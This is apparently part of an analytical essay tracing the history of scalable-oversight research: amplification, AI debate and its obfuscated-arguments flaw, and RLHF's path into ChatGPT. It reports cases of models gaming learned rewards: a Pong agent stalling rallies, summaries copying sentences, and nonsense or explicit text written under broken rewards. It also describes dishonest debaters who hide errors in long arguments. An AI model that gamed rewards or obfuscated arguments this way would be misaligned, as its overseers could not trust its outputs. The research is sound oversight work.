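The study was small and exploratory, and Ought expected larger trees to help. But neither an AI company nor the size of its models can have been the obstacle here. Christiano sat on Ought's board, according to AXRP host Daniel Filan, so the results did not come from a rival camp. If the scientific-limits view is right, people outside the companies should have hit the same difficulties, and on decomposition they did.

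### Off by a factor of 100

Christiano attributes the disappointment to the models being too small. In 2023 he estimated that debate and decomposition needed models about 100 times the size of Curie. OpenAI never announced Curie's size, but outsiders usually put it at 6 to 7 billion parameters. A hundred times that is 600 to 700 billion, almost four times the size of the largest GPT-3. Christiano didn't specify whether he meant parameters or training computation, but this makes little difference if the training data is the same, because computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

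If that estimate is about right, even OpenAI's best model was too small in 2020, and no other laboratory had announced a stronger one. Moving Christiano's team to a university or another company would not have helped, so product pressure is a poor explanation for the weak results before he left, although it could still explain what OpenAI did later. The estimate also makes his departure look more sensible, because he would have lost little by working on theory until better models were available. This is an inference, but Christiano's own explanation was that theory suited him better.

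He made the estimate in an online discussion and didn't back it up with an experiment across model sizes. The book project provides some support for it. Reinforcement learning from people's choices clearly beat plain imitation of their summaries in the 175-billion-parameter model, but the gain was smaller in a 6-billion-parameter one. But this tested RLHF more than it tested splitting up the task, and the trouble at the upper levels of the tree appeared in the large model.

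Parameter count may also be the wrong measure. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that break a long input into parts and call copies of themselves to handle each one. An 8-billion-parameter model, only slightly larger than Curie, got better at this after training on examples from a 480-billion-parameter model. The task was not Christiano's, so his estimate could still be right for the models of 2020. But the result suggests that Curie lacked ability that better training has since produced in much smaller networks. Anyone can download some of these networks, so a researcher no longer needs an employer like OpenAI to experiment with decomposition.

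### What survives in 2025 and 2026

Amplification appears in current oversight research mostly as a precursor. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites it alongside recursive reward modeling, a 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues in which models trained on human preferences help to train stronger ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists debate, prover-verifier games, self-critique and market making as proposed oversight methods, but not amplification. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) explicitly targets tasks that are hard to decompose. It relies on specialists who can each rule out some answers, so that no single person has to verify the whole.

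The closest thing to a successor to iterated amplification at OpenAI is self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in an answer to help a person judge it. The human overseer still has AI assistance, but the question is no longer broken into a tree of subquestions. OpenAI researchers published the method in 2022. The paper's first author, William Saunders, had worked on Ought's film-review experiment.

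Recursive splitting has done better as a way to make models more capable. In 2018 the tree served only to train X and wasn't used afterwards. In *Recursive Language Models*, the system builds a tree each time someone uses it. The first split has a large effect on the result, though the models often recover from a bad one. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to delegate, but mostly on tasks whose parts are smaller versions of the whole. Books had the same convenient property, but many real jobs lack it. Writing software, for example, requires searching, debugging and checking, which are different kinds of work.

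*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) addresses how to judge an agent's choice of subtasks, a question the book project avoided by using a fixed split. Rewarding an agent for solving its subtasks doesn't show whether it created the right ones, so the method also trains the model to write the rubrics it uses to grade the work. Because the same network solves the task and grades the work, the reward for good rubrics can't come from success at the task, or the grades could rise without the work improving. Amplification relied on a human overseer to choose the subtasks and judge the result. Recursive agents usually have some measure of success to train on, so their progress is weak evidence that splitting tasks makes it possible to supervise work that nobody knows how to score.

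None of these papers from 2025 and 2026 is known to come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and there is little public evidence of amplification inside the companies. If model size had been the only obstacle, OpenAI should have gone back to the full loop, with a learned way of splitting questions and a model trained on the combined answers, once it had much stronger models. By then it was also selling ChatGPT. It may have tried the loop and found that it still didn't work, or it may never have assigned anyone to try. Christiano had already left, so we can't tell which from his account.

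## Debate: from OpenAI to DeepMind to a government institute

Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, took the method from OpenAI to each of his later employers. OpenAI researchers found its most serious known flaw in 2020, and the flaw has persisted. This supports the scientific-limits view, except that the researchers who found the flaw kept working on the method.

### A game with a weak judge

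Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with the debate game described in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while trying to understand iterated amplification. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

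"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she concedes that Alaska was wrong and loses. The judge therefore sees a short exchange even when the full case for the best answer would be enormous.

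Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, an equally capable opponent will expose a liar, and telling the truth is the best way to win. Debaters choose their own answers, so nobody has to defend a false one. Irving and colleagues present the claim as something to test in each setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one number

The theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer only questions in the class P. If a model gives H a proposed solution to check, H can also settle questions in NP, such as whether a giant sudoku has a solution. Letting a second model challenge the solution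 further extends the range of questions H can settle, as does each additional round.

In symbols, Alice can win a debate about a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge H accepts her side. Computer scientists already knew that every question in a class called PSPACE takes this form when the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with very limited time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

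Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Bob asks for her count in each half. She says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half.
2. She says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes 13 to 16.
3. She says one in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob disputes the second pair.
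4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

Because her total was false, she had to give at least one false number at every step. The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number for divisors. Each round halves the range, so about a thousand rounds would settle the count for all numbers up to 300 digits long.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since real models and judges won't play perfectly. The result also assumes that Bob always knows which half contains the error. He can easily tell with 16 numbers, but with 300-digit numbers he would need far more computing power than anyone has.

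### Pixels, cats and dogs

No language model in 2018 could hold a useful debate, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from six non-black pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it had to name in advance. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With only four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time, and the honest player won on 85.2% of the images.

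When the liar did not have to name a false answer in advance and could win if the judge picked any wrong digit, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The experiment showed that evidence chosen by two opponents can inform a judge better than random evidence. It was an easy case for honesty, though, because neither player could lie about a pixel. The players searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, rather than being trained to debate.

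OpenAI staff also played a version informally among themselves with photographs of cats and dogs, in which players could say anything they liked but could each reveal only one pixel. The honest player tended to win, according to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post announcing the paper, even though the staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. DeepMind's research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), questioned whether truth would keep its advantage when facts are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters who were much better than they were at persuasion and deception.

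### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, where she tested debate with people in place of models. He told 80,000 Hours that the debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen them. Whenever a dishonest strategy worked, Barnes looked for a rule change that would defeat it and ran more debates. In 2019, dishonest debaters did well by using a term vaguely and settling its meaning only when it suited them. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which let a debater pin down what the opponent had meant earlier.

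In 2020 the team found a strategy that it couldn't defeat. A dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument for a wrong answer, containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that something must be wrong, and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

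Arithmetic gives a clean example. Multiply two secret primes of 300 digits each to get a number N. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of N, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. Bob knows this, but he has to guess which one to dispute. If he guesses wrong, he has challenged a true statement and will lose. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten again, and he has to guess correctly about 300 times in a row. Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either. (Here Bob could show the judge the quick test instead. In a physics problem he may have only a strong suspicion.)

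Telling judges to be more skeptical doesn't help. If they accept the objection "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it", debaters can use it to defeat any long argument, even a correct one. If judges require debaters to point out the mistake, obfuscated arguments win.

The problem doesn't arise in the 2018 proof because the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. It appeared in experiments with people that needed no AI model, so a shortage of computing power at OpenAI can't have caused it. Larger models may not solve it, because a stronger liar can build a more complicated argument even as a stronger honest debater finds more mistakes. Irving thinks the problem could affect any method in which models help to supervise models, including amplification.

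### Irving's moves

Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. According to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, and in 2018 he built up a larger team to train language models on human feedback. That team finished its first project in 2019. Irving left for DeepMind between then and autumn 2020, when the team, by then under Christiano, published its next paper. Christiano does not say why Irving left.

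The later dates are more certain. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK's new institute for AI safety and started work there in April 2024. The institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Irving left it in 2026 to start Resolution.

Irving's explanations don't fit the product-pressure view well. He argues in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination is important and short of resources. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed most of the safety work he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, with its scale and access to the best models. He now calls that "a bad take". He left AISI because moving back to the United States was better for his partner. He hasn't said that DeepMind deprived his research of resources. People leaving an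 employer have reasons to be polite about it, but Irving has been quite willing to criticize the companies since.

### Two theorems about debaters with limits

The first theoretical answer to obfuscation, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, came out in November 2023, weeks before Irving left DeepMind. In it, he, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. They designed debates in which both the judge and the honest debater can work within limited time, and proved that the debater arguing for the correct answer still gets the higher expected score.

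The guarantee requires the debater making a claim to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. Suppose Alice is a model that has written a large program and Bob is looking for faults in it. In the original kind of debate, Alice can leave most of the program unexplained and defend only the function Bob attacks. Under the 2023 rules, she has to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This prevents obfuscation, because she no longer splits her claim into parts that nobody can check, but it also removes much of debate's efficiency.

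Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring back the splitting and change the players' jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way until they reach something the judge can check.

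In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob no longer has to find the range that contains the factor. He can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. She can't do so reliably because she doesn't know where the factor is either, so Bob wins when neither of them can find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this protocol, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can beat any estimator if she can split her claim into subproblems she can solve and the resulting argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true is unstable. If the estimator gives each step an independent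 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that the whole argument holds is about 37%. An argument that rests on many overlapping tests of a program is more stable because it can survive doubts about any one of them.

An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting a good answer is safer than rewarding a bad one. How much this limits the protocol depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Many mathematical proofs are long and depend on every step being correct.

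According to the version of July 23, 2026, the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error that came from the definition of stability. The old definition used conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given others), while the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Three university researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and are now coauthors.

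The theorems give a partial answer to obfuscation. They assume that the human judge answers the small questions at the end reliably, and they describe what happens at equilibrium, when each player is already doing about as well as it can against the other. Training may never get there. Resolution writes that debate, its own favored method, is useless if the safe equilibria exist but practical training can't reach them. On June 29, 2026, a year after the first version of the prover-estimator paper he co-wrote, Irving told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

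### What happens when language models debate

Most experiments with language models have tested a simpler claim, that a debate helps a weaker judge choose the right answer. It does when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Weaker models acting as judges chose correctly 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one, while human judges did so 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without. A Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton found the same kind of advantage that year, but mixed results on tasks where the judge had all the information from the start.

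Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often weaker models can successfully oversee stronger ones. They measured models with Elo ratings, the system chess uses, in which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points out of eleven. In their estimates, oversight across a 400-point gap succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of three other games, one of which involved finding backdoors hidden in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its summary of the result that success fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger. Even debate failed almost half the time at the 400-point gap, which is not reassuring for a method intended for systems much stronger than their judges.

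The most recent evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, which covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges. The study recorded what judges believed before each debate, because debate would otherwise look effective when a judge already knew the answer. It also tested panels of several judges, which Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 as a remedy for people who believe what they want to hear. People corrected their judgments after watching debates. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%.

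Neither of those two figures is strong evidence. The drop has a p-value of 0.068, so it could well be chance. The p-value for the gain is 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and about two in 40 experiments would pass that threshold by luck even with no real effect. The overall pattern matters more, because most of the settings with model judges showed no gain comparable to the one in people. This casts some doubt on the plan in the 2018 paper, which was to save human time by having a model replace the human judge in most debates. But the plan called for a model trained to predict human verdicts, and a general-purpose chatbot may be a poor substitute.

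None of this work settles the obfuscation problem, which appears only in long arguments. Irving says today's models can manage only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays, whereas people can argue for hours and trade dozens of points. A debate of two or three exchanges leaves little room to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps, so good results in short debates don't rule out failure in long ones. The experiments that did produce obfuscation are still the ones Barnes ran with people.

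### What the three hosts supplied

OpenAI employed the first researchers to work on debate and gave them time to find the method's flaws. *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* shows that the team was still running debates between people in 2020, after GPT-3 had gone on sale. As with amplification, the models were still too weak to take part.

DeepMind's contribution is harder to assess. Irving led teams there that built the company's first large language models, and around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot trained mostly to answer factual questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, reviewing earlier theory on how to design debates, name mainly the 2018 paper and the one from November 2023, so Irving's years at DeepMind produced little published theory of this kind until the end. Most of that gap came before ChatGPT, and nobody could test debate in ordinary language without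 good language models, so absorption into the company's other work may not explain the gap. DeepMind also gave Irving colleagues who could prove theorems. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still there in July 2026, working on debate with Irving after he had left.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave him a closeness to national security officials, policymakers and other governments that he had not had at the companies. By the end of his time there, he spent only about a fifth of his time on alignment. He still worked on prover-estimator debate while at the institute, which suggests that this sort of theory depends more on good collaborators than on being done at a company. AISI also funded other people's research. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million, which had grown to £30 million by the time Resolution described it a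 year later.

Irving says AI companies do "hardly any" theory because experiments have worked in machine learning for decades, so people at the companies find it hard to believe that anything else will be needed. The two DeepMind coauthors on his latest paper are an exception. His explanation still fits debate better than the idea that products crowd out theory, since DeepMind kept working on debate and, as its safety team's summary shows, put much of the recent effort into experiments.

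The funder Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs. The grant will pay for theorists and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. If testing the theorems requires models that can argue for hours, Resolution will probably have to get those models from AI companies.

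## How RLHF became a product method and what that did to OpenAI's alignment team

Christiano and his colleagues built RLHF as a first step toward amplification and debate, and it became the part of their work that reached OpenAI's customers. Some of the team moved into product work with it. Up to 2022, this product work seems to have grown out of the alignment research without replacing it, since OpenAI kept researchers on tasks that people can't judge unaided. But the conceptual work and the experiments with human debaters faded, apparently after Christiano left.

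### From human choices to a reward

GPT-3 learned to continue text, which isn't the same as doing what someone asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT, the paper's version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, wrote the story.

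The training works like this:

1. People read a request with two or more answers and choose the best one. Choices are easier to use than marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that such marks drifted during training as judges got used to the model's newer answers.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose.
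3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In the second step, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If answer A, the frog story, has a score of 2 and answer B, the list of assignments, has a score of 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose the story 73% of the time. Its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the story and 1.31 if they choose the assignments. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

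In the third step, the language model maximizes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The reward model was trained only on people's judgments of fairly normal text, so its scores are unreliable for very strange text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to write cheerful text, it produced nonsense such as "easily easily easily!"

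Under this rule, the best model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Say the story and the assignments are the only possible answers, and the original model writes the story 10% of the time. With β at 0.25, the one-point difference in score multiplies the odds of the story by e⁴, or about 55, so the best model writes it 86% of the time. With β at 1, it writes the story 23% of the time.

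### Why amplification and debate needed it

Amplification and debate, like RLHF, train models on scarce human judgments, so they can use the same learning procedure. They differ from RLHF in how the judge reaches a decision. In amplification, the judge gets help from copies of the model, and in debate, the judge listens to two debaters.

Ziegler and colleagues, who included both Christiano and Irving, argued that amplification and debate require people and models to communicate in language, because people express complex ideas in words. They doubted that the language models of 2019 were ready for either method in full. Their second reason for training language models on human preferences was that it should make the models more capable. A model trained only to imitate human text doesn't learn to recover from the mistakes it makes when writing its own. OpenAI's researchers therefore knew well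 before ChatGPT that training on human preferences could have uses beyond safety.

### From a backflip to a chatbot

The first large demonstration of RLHF involved no language. When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered using an algorithm in place of the human judge, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. From 900 of these choices, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone having written a formula for a good one. Leike and two of his co-authors worked at DeepMind.

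The experiments also showed how a learned reward can go wrong. If people judged only clips from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and the rallies went on forever. So the researchers had to keep collecting judgments as the agent changed.

Christiano had hoped to have a language version by the first half of 2018. A prototype in mid-2017 used an older kind of network and didn't look promising enough to expand. The team that Irving had built up produced the work that Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019, which used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. From 5,000 human choices, the model learned to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86–88% of the time.

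Summaries went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text. People preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked the model's summaries slightly less than those of a simple program that always copied the first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some judges looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy, and that the model had learned to copy as a result. In another run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which the judges had been told to rate very low.

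In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues dealt with the judging problem by training the judges, answering their questions in a shared chat room and collecting their choices in large batches. Judges now agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the RLHF model's advantage came from writing longer summaries, but most of it remained when the researchers allowed for length.

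The paper came out in September 2020, three months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and Christiano thought the method was ready for production. InstructGPT extended it from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produced 36 pairs to learn from. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, so OpenAI's product supplied research data that a university would have struggled to get.

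Judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most of the problem with GPT-3 was that it wasn't trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't mean the smaller model knew more. When the models were the same size, judges preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models would serve OpenAI's customers better than training larger ones, at least for now.

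InstructGPT was safer in some ways, but it still followed most harmful instructions. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first, and the researchers left the question of when a model should refuse to later work. The researchers also noted that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, made up of the contractors, themselves and OpenAI's customers. A company could accept both limits in a first version of a product. For amplification and debate, the important limit was that a contractor still had to recognize a good answer.

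OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and described its training as the InstructGPT method applied to conversations. Christiano believes that a team under John Schulman built it. Schulman had coauthored the InstructGPT paper and led development of the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used, but he came from the reinforcement-learning side of the company. If Christiano is right, OpenAI used the alignment team's method for its best-known product without moving most of that team onto it.

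### Spin-out or takeover?

A spin-out moves a finished method and some of the people who know it into a product group, while the rest of the team continues its research. In a takeover, the rest of the team also ends up working on the product. Either can produce a paper like the one on InstructGPT, so telling them apart requires looking at what the remaining researchers worked on.

*Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* suggests that Christiano's seven-person team put about a fifth of its effort into the product in October 2020. Christiano was hiring one or two more people and hoped the team would keep growing.

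The product group that ended up under Ryan Lowe may not have separated cleanly at first. The InstructGPT paper, published in March 2022, still described the work as a joint project of the Alignment team, the new name for Christiano's old group, and named Lowe and Leike as its leads. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu, listed first and second on the paper, had also been the first two names on the book-summarizing paper six months earlier, in the opposite order. Both then co-wrote OpenAI's self-critique paper in June 2022. They evidently worked on InstructGPT without giving up harder problems of oversight.

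Jacob Hilton, another coauthor of the InstructGPT paper, wrote in 2022, while working at OpenAI, that the company had teams for aligning the models it was selling (practical alignment) and for aligning models beyond human supervision (scalable alignment), and that they worked closely together. He estimated that about 30 of OpenAI's researchers worked on alignment, 100 on making models more capable and 15 on policy. Of the seven people on the team at the end of 2020, four were still at the company and none had joined Anthropic. Hilton was defending his employer, and its chief executive and chief technology officer had reviewed his draft. But many colleagues could have contradicted him if the two kinds of team hadn't existed, and the papers fit his account.

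The number 30 is easier to dispute. In a reply to Hilton, Habryka said he would count InstructGPT as almost entirely capabilities research, along with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. He guessed that OpenAI had the equivalent of about ten full-time safety researchers, perhaps slightly fewer. Hilton, who had led WebGPT, answered that he had built it to explore scalable oversight and truthfulness. They disagreed about what counts as alignment research, which a headcount can't settle. Still, Habryka's lower figure is well above the 5.6 people's worth of non-product work in 2020. The two figures may not cover the same groups, but they give little support to the idea that product work took over the alignment team.

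Hilton listed self-critique, InstructGPT, WebGPT and the book summaries as examples of OpenAI's recent alignment research. All four trained language models, and none was conceptual work such as a proof about debate or an experiment with human debaters. The justification for the research had also changed. Ouyang and colleagues still called RLHF an important building block for aligning superhuman systems, but they described their approach as improving current models "instead of focusing abstractly on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist". They acknowledged that this would miss problems that arise only in superhuman systems, but it let them find out quickly whether a technique worked.

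Product pressure could explain that shift, but so could Christiano's departure. Hilton reports that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after its leader, Chris Olah, left to help found Anthropic, so losing a leader could end a line of work there. He also thought that OpenAI's leaders mostly let researchers choose their own directions and would have welcomed people starting new alignment projects. If so, OpenAI had not forbidden conceptual work in 2022 but was short of people to lead it. Hilton's opinion is weak evidence about what the leaders would have done if such work had competed with the product for staff. OpenAI came closer to testing that in 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team.

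### Did RLHF speed up AI investment?

Christiano and Habryka debated the wider effects of RLHF in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023. They argued partly about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and both acknowledged that they were guessing.

| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
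| How much investment did ChatGPT add? | At first thought $10 billion unreasonable, then probably agreed once Habryka explained what he was counting | About $10 billion |
| How much sooner will AGI arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT? | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT's success? | Little, since supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect | At least half |
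| Would someone else have developed it? | Yes, or something that worked equally well | Doubtful on the same schedule |

The disagreement over the $10 billion turned out to be the smaller one. Christiano had taken the figure to mean something close to OpenAI's own valuation, while Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by only 2–5%. Habryka reckoned that the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. He thought $10 billion, or 8–20% of that amount, was a reasonable share for the biggest AI product in years.

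They still disagreed about the number of weeks because Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go much more directly into building AGI than the average dollar of AI investment, and would count for three to five times as much. He also worried that Microsoft and Google would race each other and make regulation harder. After Reuters reported that ChatGPT had the fastest-growing user base on record, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

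The estimates in weeks are for the release of ChatGPT, for which RLHF was only partly responsible. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought ChatGPT drew so much attention mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He expected people to notice soon anyway, perhaps when OpenAI released GPT-4.

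Some of OpenAI's results count against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. In the InstructGPT study, judges preferred the full RLHF model 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate contractors' sample answers. Judges' preferences don't show what customers would buy, and a model can win many comparisons by being slightly better each time, but this is a larger difference than "nearly as well" suggests. His claim also fits awkwardly with his 2020 hiring post, in which he told applicants that GPT-3's misalignment mattered to OpenAI's bottom line. He can hold both views if cheaper methods would have fixed most of the misalignment.

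The commercial comparisons are harder to interpret. Christiano compared two OpenAI models released in 2022 and saw only a modest improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. But OpenAI had also used human feedback to train text-davinci-002, by having it imitate outputs that people rated highly, and the models may have differed in other ways. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was another commenter's guess, and others replied that Microsoft had simply trained the model badly.

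The research idea didn't depend on OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and coauthors. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues, working separately from OpenAI, also learned a reward from human evaluations of summaries. The drift penalty, too, came from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. OpenAI's main contribution was to make the method work on much larger networks.

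Habryka's doubt was about turning RLHF into a product. He noted that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF training, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had also trained its chatbot Sparrow with human feedback, but Irving helped lead that work, so it wasn't independent of OpenAI either. Christiano answered that Schulman, who liked making useful things and specialized in reinforcement learning, would have built this or something equally good. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that someone could have talked him out of it.

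Christiano probably has the better case that RLHF would have arrived anyway, since several groups had most of the ingredients and companies had a growing reason to combine them. But Habryka is more convincing that RLHF mattered to the business sooner than many of its developers expected. If he is even partly right, OpenAI's alignment researchers helped create the commercial pressure that Leike complained about in 2024.

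### What RLHF does in 2026

RLHF is now one of several methods that companies use after a language model has learned to predict text. Some of the alternatives keep the human choices but drop the separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three, of which the best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from 2023. It starts from the formula for the best possible model under the drift penalty. Solved for the reward, that formula gives

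r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the request and so cancels out when people compare two answers to it. The language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward model's scores, and the loss from the second step of RLHF trains the language model directly. Another method on the list needs no comparisons at all, only a label for each answer that marks it as desirable or undesirable.

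Other methods replace the human judge with a model. In one that Anthropic published in late 2022, the model follows written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. Christiano had discussed something similar at OpenAI, where researchers thought models might one day predict human preferences well enough that nobody would need to collect new ones.

In mathematics and programming, companies can often reward a model for a correct result without asking people to judge its answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason this way in January 2025, then used reward models based on human preferences to make its general answers more helpful and less harmful. The leading American companies disclose too little about their 2026 models for outsiders to tell how much of the training still depends on human preferences.

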